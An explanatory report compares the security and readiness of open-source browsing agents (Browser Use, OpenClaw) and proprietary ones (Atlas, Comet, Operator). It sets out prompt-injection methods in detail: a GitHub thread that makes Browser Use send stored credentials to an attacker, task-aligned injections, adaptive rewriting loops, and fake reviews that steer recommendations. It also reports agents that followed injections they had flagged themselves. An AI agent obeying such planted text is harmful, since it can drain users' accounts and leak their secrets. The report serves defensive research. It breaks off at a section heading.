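# Security and readiness of open-source browsing and computer-use agents compared with proprietary ones

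## What browsing and computer-use agents are, and what "open source" covers

A browsing agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, reads web pages and then clicks, types and follows links for a user. A computer-use agent does the same with a whole computer, so it can also open files, run commands and work inside other applications. An agent's model writes text, as a chatbot's does, but other software carries out that text as actions instead of just showing it to a person.

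That other software is the harness. It builds the prompt (everything the model receives as input), runs the actions the model picks, and enforces the limits its developers wrote. An agent is the model and the harness together. When people call an agent open source, they normally mean that anyone can read the harness's code. Examples are Browser Use, a browsing agent, and OpenClaw, a computer-use agent that takes instructions by chat. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are closed, or proprietary, because their makers do not publish the harness.

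### Paying a bill, one step at a time

Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's electricity bill and pay it. The agent does this in small steps, looking at a page, acting, and looking again to see what changed.

The harness has to turn each web page into something the model can process. The most common way, according to *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025), is to extract the page's underlying structure, the tree of headings, boxes and buttons that the browser uses to draw the page. This structure can be very long. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a single text box that takes more than 100 lines of code to describe. Browsers also keep a shorter version for screen readers, called the accessibility tree. It describes the same box in a few lines and includes a reference number, so the model can output a command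 such as "type into element 39" for the harness to carry out. The harness can instead send a screenshot, which preserves the layout. This helps when a pop-up covers half the page, but the model must then work out where in the image to click, and Vardanyan found models unreliable on targets as small as the day cells of a calendar. Some agents use both text and screenshots.

Next the harness builds the prompt. In Browser Use, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available actions, the user's task, and the content of the current page, along with details such as the page's address. The model answers in a fixed format that names an action and its target, such as clicking the link to the invoices. The harness parses the answer and carries out the action in the browser. A new page loads and the loop starts over. The login form, the list of invoices, the payment form and the receipt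 may each take one or more turns.

Untrusted content enters when the harness reads the page. The page contains text from the electricity company, its advertisers and perhaps another customer in a comment box, and all of it goes into the same prompt as the user's request. The harness then acts through the user's logged-in session, so if the agent presses "Pay", the money leaves the user's account no matter who prompted the payment. Prompt injection can turn untrusted content into actions in that session. It is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user, such as a line on the invoice page that names a different account to pay.

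*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing term, the "lethal trifecta", for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted outside content, and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services. The bill-paying agent meets all three conditions because it has the user's payment details, reads the supplier's web page and can submit a form that sends money. The paper argues that such an agent faces more than a content-moderation problem, because a planted instruction can bypass the user's authorisation.

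An OpenClaw user might send the request about the bill from Telegram. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how an adapter for the messaging service checks the sender against an allowlist, a list of permitted senders, and passes the message to a central server called the Gateway. Another component assembles the prompt, adding earlier conversation and any installed skills, which are add-ons of instructions and scripts. The actions the model chooses may then run in a browser or as commands on the user's own machine. Outside text can therefore arrive in a chat message or a skill as well as on a web page, and a successful injection can reach files and programs outside the browser.

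### Harness, model and hosting

"Open" can describe the harness's code. OpenClaw, for example, has an MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute its code. "Open" can also describe the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. People can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, but can use a closed model only as a service. More loosely, "open" can describe an agent that people host on their own or their organisation's machines instead of a vendor's.

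An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others. OpenClaw lets users replace the model, and Suwansathit and colleagues note that Claude, GPT, Llama or a locally hosted model can all work behind the same interface. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, said that OpenClaw's rise challenges the hypothesis that an agent can be reliable and safe only if a single provider controls its model, memory, tools and security.

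The OpenClaw harness can run with different companies' models, either through a provider or on the user's own hardware. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026), new setups of the August 2026 release use GPT-5.6 models by default with OpenAI, and Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, when run locally. OpenClaw also describes NemoClaw, a package from the chip maker NVIDIA that installs the same harness with NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on the user's own hardware. By contrast, Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* describes OpenAI's "dots" as persistent agents that work around the clock from OpenAI's servers.

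| Combination | Harness | Model | Where it runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | Open | Closed | Harness wherever the user starts it; model on a remote service | Mudryi and colleagues |
| OpenClaw 2.0, OpenAI setup | Open | Closed (GPT-5.6) | Harness self-hosted; model on a remote service | ETV Bharat |
| OpenClaw 2.0, local setup | Open | Open-weight (Gemma 4) | Both on the user's machine | ETV Bharat |
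| NemoClaw | Open | Open-weight (Nemotron) | Both on the user's hardware | OpenClaw |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Closed | Closed | Browser on the user's computer; model on a remote service | Vardanyan |
| OpenAI's dots | Closed | Closed | OpenAI's servers | Xataka |

Self-hosting the harness does not keep data local if the model runs elsewhere. OpenClaw's incognito mode keeps the normal transcript off the disk, but the model provider still receives every message, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). If someone runs OpenClaw on a laptop with GPT-5.6 and gives it an electricity bill to handle, the bill's contents still go to a remote company.

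"Open against closed" therefore covers more than one comparison. OpenClaw with GPT-5.6 differs from OpenAI's dots in its harness and hosting, but outsiders can't inspect the model in either. OpenClaw with GPT-5.6 and OpenClaw with Gemma 4 share the same public code, so a flaw in that code is present in both, but the two models may differ considerably in how readily they obey text planted on a page. Mudryi and colleagues report that larger models tend to resist injection better, though they call it inconclusive whether smaller ones are inherently more vulnerable. If a test found that an open agent fell for more attacks than a closed one, nobody could attribute the difference to openness unless the testers had held the model and hosting fixed.

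### The main systems

Browser Use is a browsing agent that drives a Chromium-based browser and lets users choose the model. Its team reported an 89.1% success rate on WebVoyager, a benchmark of everyday tasks on live websites, and by May 2025 the project had over 60,000 stars (roughly, user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Mudryi and colleagues chose it for their security review because it had the highest WebVoyager score in their comparison and its code was open to read. In the same 2025 comparison, Skyvern 2.0, another open-source browsing agent, scored 85.8%, and OpenAI's closed Operator scored 87%. The open agents were therefore already level with a leading closed one at completing tasks in 2025. Vardanyan cautions that such scores are weak evidence of reliability or safety in real operation.

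OpenClaw is younger and has changed much faster. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had founded the document-software company PSPDFKit, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a weekend project that ran on a Mac, took instructions over WhatsApp and used Anthropic's Claude. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on January 27, 2026, then OpenClaw two days later. When it became OpenClaw, the project added support for several models and a marketplace for skills called ClawHub. It gained 60,000 GitHub stars in four days and had passed 360,000 by late April. But Li and colleagues found that in early 2026 it had no steering committee, no security response team and no required code review for skills on ClawHub.

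In February 2026 Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. He promised in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that the project would move to a foundation and stay open and independent, and Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the same effect. The foundation is now an American non-profit with a full-time staff, and its stated purpose is to keep the code open and the project neutral between AI companies. Its ties to OpenAI make that neutrality a little awkward. By the foundation's own account, Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, he leads a team inside OpenAI that works on OpenClaw, and OpenAI is a major donor (though the University of Michigan gives more). These ties don't close the code, but they do mean that an employee of a company that makes closed agents directs the best-known open one.

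OpenClaw is still under heavy development. In its post on the 2.0 release, the project counted 933 contributors and over 16,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, after a period of 106 releases in 230 days. Later releases include OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), which added full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

Among the proprietary agents, Anthropic's computer use dates from October 2024 and gives Claude tools for controlling a desktop and a browser. Anthropic later added a browser extension, Claude for Chrome. Perplexity announced Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025, and followed OpenClaw with its own agent, Personal Computer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent mode, in October 2025 and introduced the dots in 2026. Steinberger himself seems to use the dots. In an interview for trend's *Chancen der KI* (2026), he mentioned that his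 personal agent, Dots, had warned him that morning of a clash in his calendar. Microsoft Scout, an always-on work agent, is harder to classify because it combines OpenClaw's open-source technology with Microsoft's own security controls. An outsider can read part of the product's code in OpenClaw's repository but cannot tell from it how the rest behaves.

### The vocabulary of security reviews, and readiness

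In a white-box review, reviewers can read the agent's source code, as Mudryi and colleagues did with Browser Use. A black-box tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. Vardanyan's October 2025 trial of ChatGPT Atlas tested usability, not security, but he had the same limited view. He watched the agent struggle, sometimes for minutes, to pick a day on a simple calendar, and concluded that its behaviour was consistent with working from screenshots, but he could not check the code to confirm this.

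When a flaw becomes public, the project or a security body usually publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. A CVE is a public identifier for one software flaw, and a CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Mudryi and colleagues reported two flaws in Browser Use. One, CVE-2025-47241, scored 9.3 and let an attacker get around the list of permitted websites. The developers fixed it in the next version. The other, which scored 8.8 and had no CVE, let a malicious page extract the user's stored credentials.

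Counts of flaws need the same care. Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, while Li and colleagues, relying on public trackers, report more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs by April. They used different counting rules, so comparing totals for open and closed agents requires knowing what each total includes.

Readiness is harder to measure. Mudryi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the open-source version of Browser Use was not meant for production use "as-is", because it lacked critical defences and any means of monitoring the agent's security while it ran. On this view, an agent is ready if it ships with the protections and monitoring that real use requires. It also needs people to maintain it. Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, reported that the volunteers then running OpenClaw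 were struggling to keep up with its technical and logistical demands. The OpenClaw Foundation has since hired engineers, and when the software company Red Hat became a sponsor, Watt (2026), in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*, gave enterprise readiness as one of the aims.

Readiness also depends on who will use the agent. ETV Bharat reports that OpenClaw 2.0 is said to be ready for one operator or one team but not for a product that serves many separate customers, because its controls on shared sessions are a convenience and do not isolate customers from one another. The person with the electricity bill is a single operator, so this limit does not rule out their use. Vardanyan would still object. He argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is too high for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and work accounts, and that general-purpose agents are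 not safe to run unsupervised. He has a stake in that conclusion, since he founded a company whose agent follows the specialised design he recommends. But his objection depends on what the agent can access, so it would apply to Atlas as much as to OpenClaw.

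## How text on a web page takes over an agent, and how often it works

When the bill-paying agent opens the electricity company's site, its harness puts the page and the user's request into one prompt, which makes prompt injection possible. Mudryi and colleagues read the files that combine the two in Browser Use, an open-source agent. Outsiders cannot see how a closed agent's harness does this.

### How Browser Use built its prompt in 2025

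The version they reviewed filled in a template that began with the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the list of available actions. The user's task came next, introduced as the model's "ultimate task". The harness then listed the names of any secrets the user had supplied. It gave the model only placeholders for the username and password, and replaced any placeholder in the model's answer with the real value before typing it into the page. (An injection can still steal secrets handled this way, as the next section explains.) The content of the current page came last, between a line of text marking its start and another marking its end.

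The harness repeats this at every step, so an attacker needs the agent to load a malicious page only once. In the reviewers' demonstration, that page was a GitHub discussion thread, where anyone with an account can post. The user had asked the agent, running on GPT-4o, to read through a project's threads. One of them contained text formatted to look like the harness's own part of the prompt, with a new ultimate task, which the model took up.

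Mudryi and colleagues found only one defence against this in the code, the list of permitted websites, which had the flaw described earlier. The template had no instruction to distrust page content, and developers had no supported way to add an outside checker.

### Why the model has no firm boundary

Better markers around the page would give only limited protection. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send its command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It receives the system prompt, the task and the page as one sequence and generates its output from all of it. The markers at the start and end of the page are part of that sequence too, and an attacker can imitate them. Developers do train models to give the user's instructions more weight than a page's, and this helps a lot,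 as the measurements below show. But training only makes a model more likely to favor the user's instructions, and the harness cannot enforce that preference as it could a rule.

Ordinary pages are also full of instructions. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives button labels, navigation elements and help text as examples. An agent that ignored all of these could not pay a bill, so the model must repeatedly judge whether an instruction on the page serves the user's task.

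*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack on that judgement called task-aligned injection. The planted text is written to look like help with the agent's current task, rather than an order to ignore its instructions. It might be a notice that this version of the site is out of date, or a comment recommending an extra step for a more complete result. The attacker only needs to post a comment, a review or an advertisement where the agent will read it. According to Shapira and colleagues, the technique is especially effective on open-ended tasks such as summarising a page, because the agent plans its own steps for these and an extra one looks natural.

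Attacks aimed at nine kinds of harm had reported success rates of 80% to 100% across four agents, including the open-source Browser Use and OpenAI's closed Operator. That range combines different harms and models, so it does not show whether Browser Use did worse than Operator. But the attacks also worked on Operator, so a closed harness alone is not enough to prevent them.

The same mistake by the model could do more or less damage depending on the type of agent. An agent that runs as a browser extension works inside the user's own browser, with its open sessions and permissions. If the user had once allowed a video-call site to use the camera, planted text could lead the agent to join a call there with the camera on. An agent that opens a fresh browser on the user's machine starts without saved logins, but it can still read local files. Operator runs remotely and cannot reach those files,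 although it may keep logins between sessions.

Models can follow planted instructions even when they are able to recognise them as an injection. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models in two separate runs on the same pages. In one run, they asked each model only whether the page contained an injection. In the other, they gave it a user's task to carry out on the page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the other run. The share of pages on which a model followed an injection it had flagged varied considerably between recent models. It was 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra and 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5.

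### Does it matter that the page comes last?

Mudryi and colleagues consider the order of the prompt itself a design flaw. They reason that language models give the most weight to the beginning and end of a prompt, so web page text has too much influence if the harness puts it at the end.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The cited study, by Liu and colleagues, measures how well a model uses a piece of information depending on where it sits in a long input. A model can find a sentence without obeying it, and the user wants the agent to find things on the page. The same study also suggests that the system prompt, which comes first, would get extra weight.

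The paper is also inconsistent about the order. Its text and sample template put the page last, but a numbered list in the same chapter puts the page second and the user's task last, which by the same argument would favour the user. The reviewers also did not test the effect of order by swapping the two parts and counting how many attacks succeed. They showed that injection works on Browser Use, but not that the order is the reason.

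*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that position matters somewhat. The study planted a block of fake reviews at the top, middle or bottom of a page and asked three models to recommend a business, with 500 queries for each position. The block was least effective in the middle for all three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, recommended the attacker's business 22.8% of the time with the block at the top, 13.0% with it in the middle and 17.4% with it at the bottom. The top worked better than the bottom, but the choice of model mattered far more than position, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not fall below 77% in any position. The evidence is indirect because moving text within a page isn't quite the same as moving the page within the prompt.

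Putting the page last may well raise the risk a little. Putting it somewhere else would still leave the attacker's text in the prompt.

### Changing the harness and keeping the model

*WebTrap Park* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) compares four open-source harnesses running the same model, GPT-4o. Its platform has 1,226 test tasks on specially prepared web pages and records what the agent clicks and types there, so testers do not have to rely on the agent's own logs. The security score, which is the share of attacks that fail, was 77.41% for Agent-E, 76.02% for SeeAct, 72.26% for Browser Use and 61.67% for Skyvern.

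Each of these scores is an average over three dangers: prompt injection, harmful user requests, and deceptive website design. The harnesses scored much closer together on injection alone, with Agent-E at 79.17%, SeeAct at 73.25%, Browser Use at 71.27% and Skyvern at 71.16%. Skyvern's low average comes mostly from its 35.25% on deceptive design.

Wu and colleagues then kept Browser Use, in its text-only mode, and changed the model. GPT-4o averaged 72.26% and Claude 4 Sonnet 65.01%, while the open-weight models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 averaged 55.83% and 54.90%. They concluded that proprietary models have a distinct advantage in security. This is true of the averages, but not of injection. There Qwen2.5 scored 69.30%, almost as high as GPT-4o's 71.27%, and Claude 4 Sonnet came last with 51.54%. The proprietary models owed most of their lead to refusing harmful requests from users, where both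 scored above 90% and the two open-weight models about 66%. (DeepSeek-V3 scored 65.79% on injection. Wu and colleagues class it as proprietary, although anyone can download its weights.)

They also ran some of the harnesses with other models. These are the scores for injection alone, with a dash where they report no result:

| Harness | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 79.17% | 58.77% | 66.45% |
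| SeeAct | 73.25% | – | – |
| Browser Use, text only | 71.27% | 51.54% | – |
| Browser Use, vision on | – | 67.00% | 50.44% |
| Skyvern | 71.16% | 71.60% | 44.52% |

No harness is the safest with every model. Agent-E was the safest with GPT-4o and o3, but Skyvern was the safest with Claude 4 Sonnet and the least safe with o3. Turning on the Browser Use setting that lets the model see the page raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score by 15 points. A developer who chose a harness based on its GPT-4o results and then changed the model could end up with a weaker combination than the one they rejected.

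All of these models are now old, with none newer than mid-2025. The score also makes incapable agents look secure, because an agent that cannot work a website will also fail to do what an attacker wants. All four harnesses are open source, so the results don't show how a closed one would have done.

### Fixed injections and adapted ones

Chen and colleagues tested newer models against an attacker that could learn. Eight of the nine authors list Perplexity, the maker of Comet, as an affiliation, and the paper presents a detector they trained, so they have some interest in showing that injection is a serious problem and that detectors help. They did not test Comet. Their material is unusually realistic, though, because most of the injections come from live websites that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

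Each of the 1,024 tasks had an ordinary user request, a page with a planted injection, and a test, fixed in advance, of whether the attacker's goal had been reached. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with invented files, messages and private data. The first attempt used the injection as originally written. After each failure, one model analyzed what the agent had done, another rewrote the injection, and the sandbox was reset. The rewrite could change the injection's wording, format or position, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The process stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

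The table gives attack success rates, so lower figures are better. The attacker achieves answer-only goals through what the agent tells the user. State-changing goals require the agent to alter something in an application.

| Model | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | State-changing goals, adapted | Answer-only goals, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
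| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

An attacker who could adapt succeeded against Kimi K2 on nearly every task and against Sonnet 5 on fewer than a third. Against the original injections, all seven models look fairly safe and Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5, but those results rest on only a few successful attacks, 6 of 1,024 on Kimi K2 and 21 on Sonnet 5.

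For the person with the electricity bill, an answer-only attack might make the agent report the wrong amount due, while a state-changing attack might make it send a message or submit a form. The models differ most on state-changing attacks, which are also more dangerous. Even so, Sonnet 5's 7.90% is well above the 1% that Vardanyan considers too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

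In further runs, Chen and colleagues put their own detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which lowered the overall rate only to 84.18%. The agent also finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 state-changing attacks that succeeded, so a user who sees that a bill was paid may not notice that the agent did something else as well.

Some tasks seem to leave every model vulnerable. Attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 tasks, which make up about nine in ten of the 314 tasks where attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5.

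The results also depend on what the testers count as success. The 2.05% for Sonnet 5 counts only attacks that reached the whole goal. In the separate test of detection and obedience, Sonnet 5 followed injections it had flagged on 19.74% of pages. The judge in that test also counted partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that only the injection had asked for. The two tests differed in other ways too, but someone quoting a single rate for Sonnet 5 could choose either figure.

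### What 64 independent tries would predict

Part of the increase could come simply from trying more often. If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability, *p*, as the original injection, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^64.

For Sonnet 5, *p* is 0.0205 and the formula gives 73%, far above the observed rate of 31%. For GPT-5.5, *p* is 0.0049 and the formula gives 27%, far below the observed rate of 65%.

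The formula's prediction can be too high because *p* is an average over tasks that are not equally difficult to attack. In an extreme case, the original injection would always work on 21 tasks and never on the other 1,003, so repeating it 64 times would leave the success rate at 2.05%. Real tasks are less clear-cut, but whenever some are harder to attack than others, repeated tries succeed less often than the formula predicts.

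It can be too low because the attacker rewrote the text after each failure, using what the failure had revealed, so the chance of success could rise from one attempt to the next. Both effects were presumably present for both models, but the hard tasks had more influence with Sonnet 5, and the rewriting had more influence with GPT-5.5.

Chen and colleagues also report Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate after eight attempts, which shows the two effects together. The formula predicts 28% after eight attempts and 93% after 64, while the observed rates were 79% and 94%. The close match after 64 attempts is a coincidence. Rewriting broke most of the tasks within the first eight attempts, and the next 56 added only about 15 points.

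A low success rate for fixed injections is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. Unlike the attacker in this experiment, someone who leaves a comment on the electricity company's site cannot watch the victim's agent fail, but they could practise on their own copy of the agent. They can do this privately and as often as they like with Browser Use, whereas with a closed agent they would have to practise on the vendor's service, where the vendor might notice.

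All these rates also apply only once the agent has reached a page with an injection, and such pages seem to be rare. Zendel and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. The figures for original injections are probably more relevant to a user whom nobody is targeting, while the adapted figures are a better guide for someone whose agent reads a mailbox that strangers can write to.

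### Older attacks on newer models

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reported that none of 140 attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. Saban, who is affiliated with the AI-evaluation company Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, rewrote attacks from earlier papers by hand and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using imitation websites such as a bank and an email service. Before exclusions, two of 158 attacks succeeded, both in a banking task that he excluded because the correct answer had changed during the experiment. The benchmark has 793 episodes, but 564 of them are single-step tests on two older models, so the result for the newer models is based on far fewer episodes than the paper's title suggests.

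Saban also varied the system prompt. One version warned the model that all page content was untrusted, and another told it to follow any instructions or notices it saw on the page. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks under every version, and he concluded that its resistance comes from the model, not the prompt. If he is right, the missing warning in Browser Use's template matters less with a newer model. But since every attack failed, his results cannot show how much a warning would help against an attack that sometimes works.

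Saban's zero success rate is consistent with the high rates that Chen and colleagues found, because he mostly used fixed attacks, and their fixed attacks rarely worked either. He also tried one automated attacker, which added random strings to the hand-written text, and it failed in all 100 episodes. But it had only five attempts per case, and the only feedback it got from a failed attempt was that it had failed, so it couldn't improve its attacks until one worked. The attacker in BrowseSafe++, by contrast, got an analysis of every failure. Saban says his result puts no limit on what a stronger automated attacker could do.

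He also audited the reproducibility of six older papers with headline success rates of up to 98%. He checked whether the model each paper had attacked was still available and whether the exact attack text had been released. By his count, four of the six combine a retired model with unreleased text, so nobody can repeat the original result. His own table, however, marks only two papers as not reproducible and gives the other four at least some route to reproduction. Still, he found at least one of the two problems behind every headline rate above 25%. One of the best-known figures, 58.3%, also counts agents that took an intermediate step towards the attacker's goal. In the same paper, only 0% to 17% of attacks fully achieved that goal.

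Open-weight models have the advantage that researchers can repeat an attack on them years later, because nobody can withdraw a model that has already been downloaded. Saban had planned to test the proprietary Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which two of the six papers had attacked, but it was no longer available through Anthropic's service.

Saban also found that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did much worse when the hand-written attack was in a coding agent's skill file than when it was on a web page. The most effective attack on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 40 episodes, and the most effective one on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100. He suggests that developers have focused on hardening models against malicious web pages because researchers have tested those so heavily. OpenClaw reads both web pages and skills, so a model that resists attacks on web pages may still be vulnerable to attacks in skills.

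### Four shipped products

The tests by Wu, Chen and Saban used open harnesses or ones the researchers had set up. Zendel and colleagues also tested four products as vendors ship them: Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Perplexity's Comet, Brave's assistant and OpenAI's Codex browser. They put up a page of reviews of fictitious businesses and asked each product for a recommendation, 20 times for each of two attacks. One attack was a conventional injection, with a command addressed to the model. The other used false claims about competitors, written as ordinary customer reviews, to lead the model to the conclusion the attacker wanted without giving it a command.

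| Product | Chose the attacker's business after a conventional injection | Chose it after false reviews with no command |
|---|---|---|
| Edge with Copilot | 20% | 100% |
| Comet | 0% | 60% |
| Codex browser | 0% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |

The second attack is not, strictly speaking, prompt injection, because the planted text contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands will not catch it. The attack works because the agent has to rely on what strangers write. The same reviews might also have fooled a person, but an agent may go on to make the booking.

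The figures are rough because, with only 20 trials, an attack that works 10% of the time would have about a one-in-eight chance of failing every time. The researchers used one page and report no runs on a clean version of it, so Brave's 100% under both attacks is hard to interpret. The assistant might have favoured that business for some other reason. The outcome was also only a recommendation, so it is closer to the answer-only goals in BrowseSafe++ than to the state-changing ones. Two of the five authors have worked for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, although they say that it neither funded nor directed the research.

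Even so, the trial makes it hard to argue that closed products have solved the problem. Saban quotes an OpenAI post about its closed browser Atlas, in which the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

### Harness, model and openness

The largest differences anyone has measured under equal conditions come from the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues changed only the model, the success rate of adapted attacks ranged from 31% to 95%. Success rates can also differ widely between versions of the same company's model. According to Anthropic figures cited by Saban, repeated browser attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios with Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% with Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from Anthropic's own test, and later results for Sonnet 5 suggest that a stronger attacker would succeed more often, but Sonnet 4.6 is probably more resistant than Sonnet 4.5.

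The harness also matters, though how much is less clear. In WebTrap Park, changing the harness moved the injection score by 8 points with GPT-4o, 20 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 22 with o3. Changing the model moved it by 2 points in SeeAct and by 17 to 27 in the other three harnesses, so neither effect was clearly larger. None of these studies repeats the comparison with current models. The harness also determines which files, logins and tools a hijacked model can use, which success rates don't measure.

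The two open-weight models in Chen and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, did worst, but two closed Gemini models were within three points of them. Both open-weight models date from 2025, before Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 came out, so their age could explain the gap just as well as their openness. In WebTrap Park, the closed models resisted injection no better than the open-weight ones.

It is still unknown whether public harness code makes injection more likely to succeed, because none of these studies ran the same model in both an open harness and a closed one. An open harness does let users choose the model. If the figures from Chen and colleagues carried over to Browser Use, replacing Kimi K2 with Sonnet 5 would cut an adaptive attacker's success rate on state-changing goals from about nine in ten to one in thirteen. Users of a closed agent can switch models only if the vendor offers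 the option.

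## How agents store and use passwords and other secrets

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends partly on which secrets it can reach. The bill-paying agent needs the password for the electricity company's site and perhaps a card number. OpenClaw also needs API keys, which are long strings of characters that a program sends in place of a password when it calls an online service such as a language model.

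### Four places a secret can sit

A password typed into the chat becomes part of the prompt, so the model's provider receives it at every step for as long as the conversation stays in the prompt. The harness may also save it in a transcript. According to Help Net Security, OpenClaw 2.0 keeps a limited, unencrypted copy of the transcript in the browser's profile so that the app starts faster. To steal the password, a prompt injection only has to make the model repeat it, for example in a form that the agent submits to the attacker.

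Keys that the harness itself needs are usually stored in a file on disk, because it must have them before any conversation starts. Other programs running under the user's account can normally read this file, and so can an agent with tools for opening files or running commands. To steal the keys through such an agent, an attacker's prompt injection has to make it both read the file and send the contents somewhere.

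An agent doesn't need a password in a logged-in session. After the user logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request to show that the user has logged in. A hijacked agent in that browser can do anything the site allows without asking for the password again, such as changing the account that refunds go to. The attacker usually doesn't learn the password, and their access ends when the session does. But a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, gives no protection once the user has completed it.

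When the vendor runs the browser, the cookies sit on the vendor's servers. A hijacked agent can still act in any session open in the hosted browser. The vendor's staff, or someone who breaks into its servers, might also reach many customers' data at once. Mudryi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a screenshot of a banking page, saved for debugging, exposes a user's card number to every engineer with access to the monitoring system.

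### Browser Use's placeholders

Browser Use tries to keep passwords out of the prompt. Mudryi and colleagues credit the project with introducing this technique, which works as follows in the version they reviewed in 2025:

1. The user gives the harness a list that pairs a name with each secret, for example "x_password" with the real password. The list stays on the machine that runs the harness.
2. The harness puts only the names into the prompt.
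3. When the agent reaches a login form, the model answers with an action such as typing the placeholder for "x_password" into the password box.
4. The harness finds the placeholder in that answer and replaces it with the real password.
5. The browser types the real password into the page.

Neither the model nor its provider therefore receives the password, so the model can't reveal it. This protection has a small gap after the fifth step, because the harness reads the page again. Browsers show a password as dots, but a username or card number stays visible and could reach the model in the next prompt or screenshot.

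The scheme does not control where the password goes. Mudryi and colleagues thought the developers had meant the list of permitted websites to work with the secrets, but found nothing in the code that connected the two. The harness would fill in the electricity password on any page if the model's output called for it. A password could also reach the wrong site without an attacker, since a model with access to several secrets might send the bank password to the electricity company.

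The reviewers call the scheme a workaround. They think the underlying problem is that the agent uses a person's own credentials, which normally give access to the whole account. A credential that could only be used to pay this month's bill would be much less useful to a thief, but few sites offer one.

### The 2025 proof of concept

Mudryi and colleagues demonstrated the weakness with the malicious GitHub thread described earlier. They gave Browser Use an invented username and password, and the thread contained injected instructions for the model to visit a site the researchers controlled and submit every secret listed in its prompt.

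The model had only the placeholders, so it could submit only those. But the harness couldn't distinguish this request from an ordinary login, so it replaced the placeholders with the invented username and password, which went to the reviewers' site. The attacker didn't need to know the secrets' names, because they were in the model's prompt.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works, because the paper reports no success rate and the user's task sent the agent straight to the malicious page. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and newer models resist fixed injections like this one much better. However, the replacement step is ordinary code that works the same way with every model, so a better model only makes the attack less likely to reach that step.

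The reviewers had not set a list of permitted websites, so the agent could visit any address. A list containing only GitHub should have blocked it from visiting their site, apart from the bypass covered in the next section. But if the agent had been logged in to GitHub, an injected instruction could still have led it to post the password there as a public comment.

Browser Use releases from later in 2025 let users assign secrets to particular sites. The harness then fills in a placeholder only if the current page's address matches, so an injection that sends the agent to the attacker's site gets no password there. These releases still accept the older format, in which any site can receive any secret, so users get this protection only if they use the newer one.

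### OpenClaw's plain files

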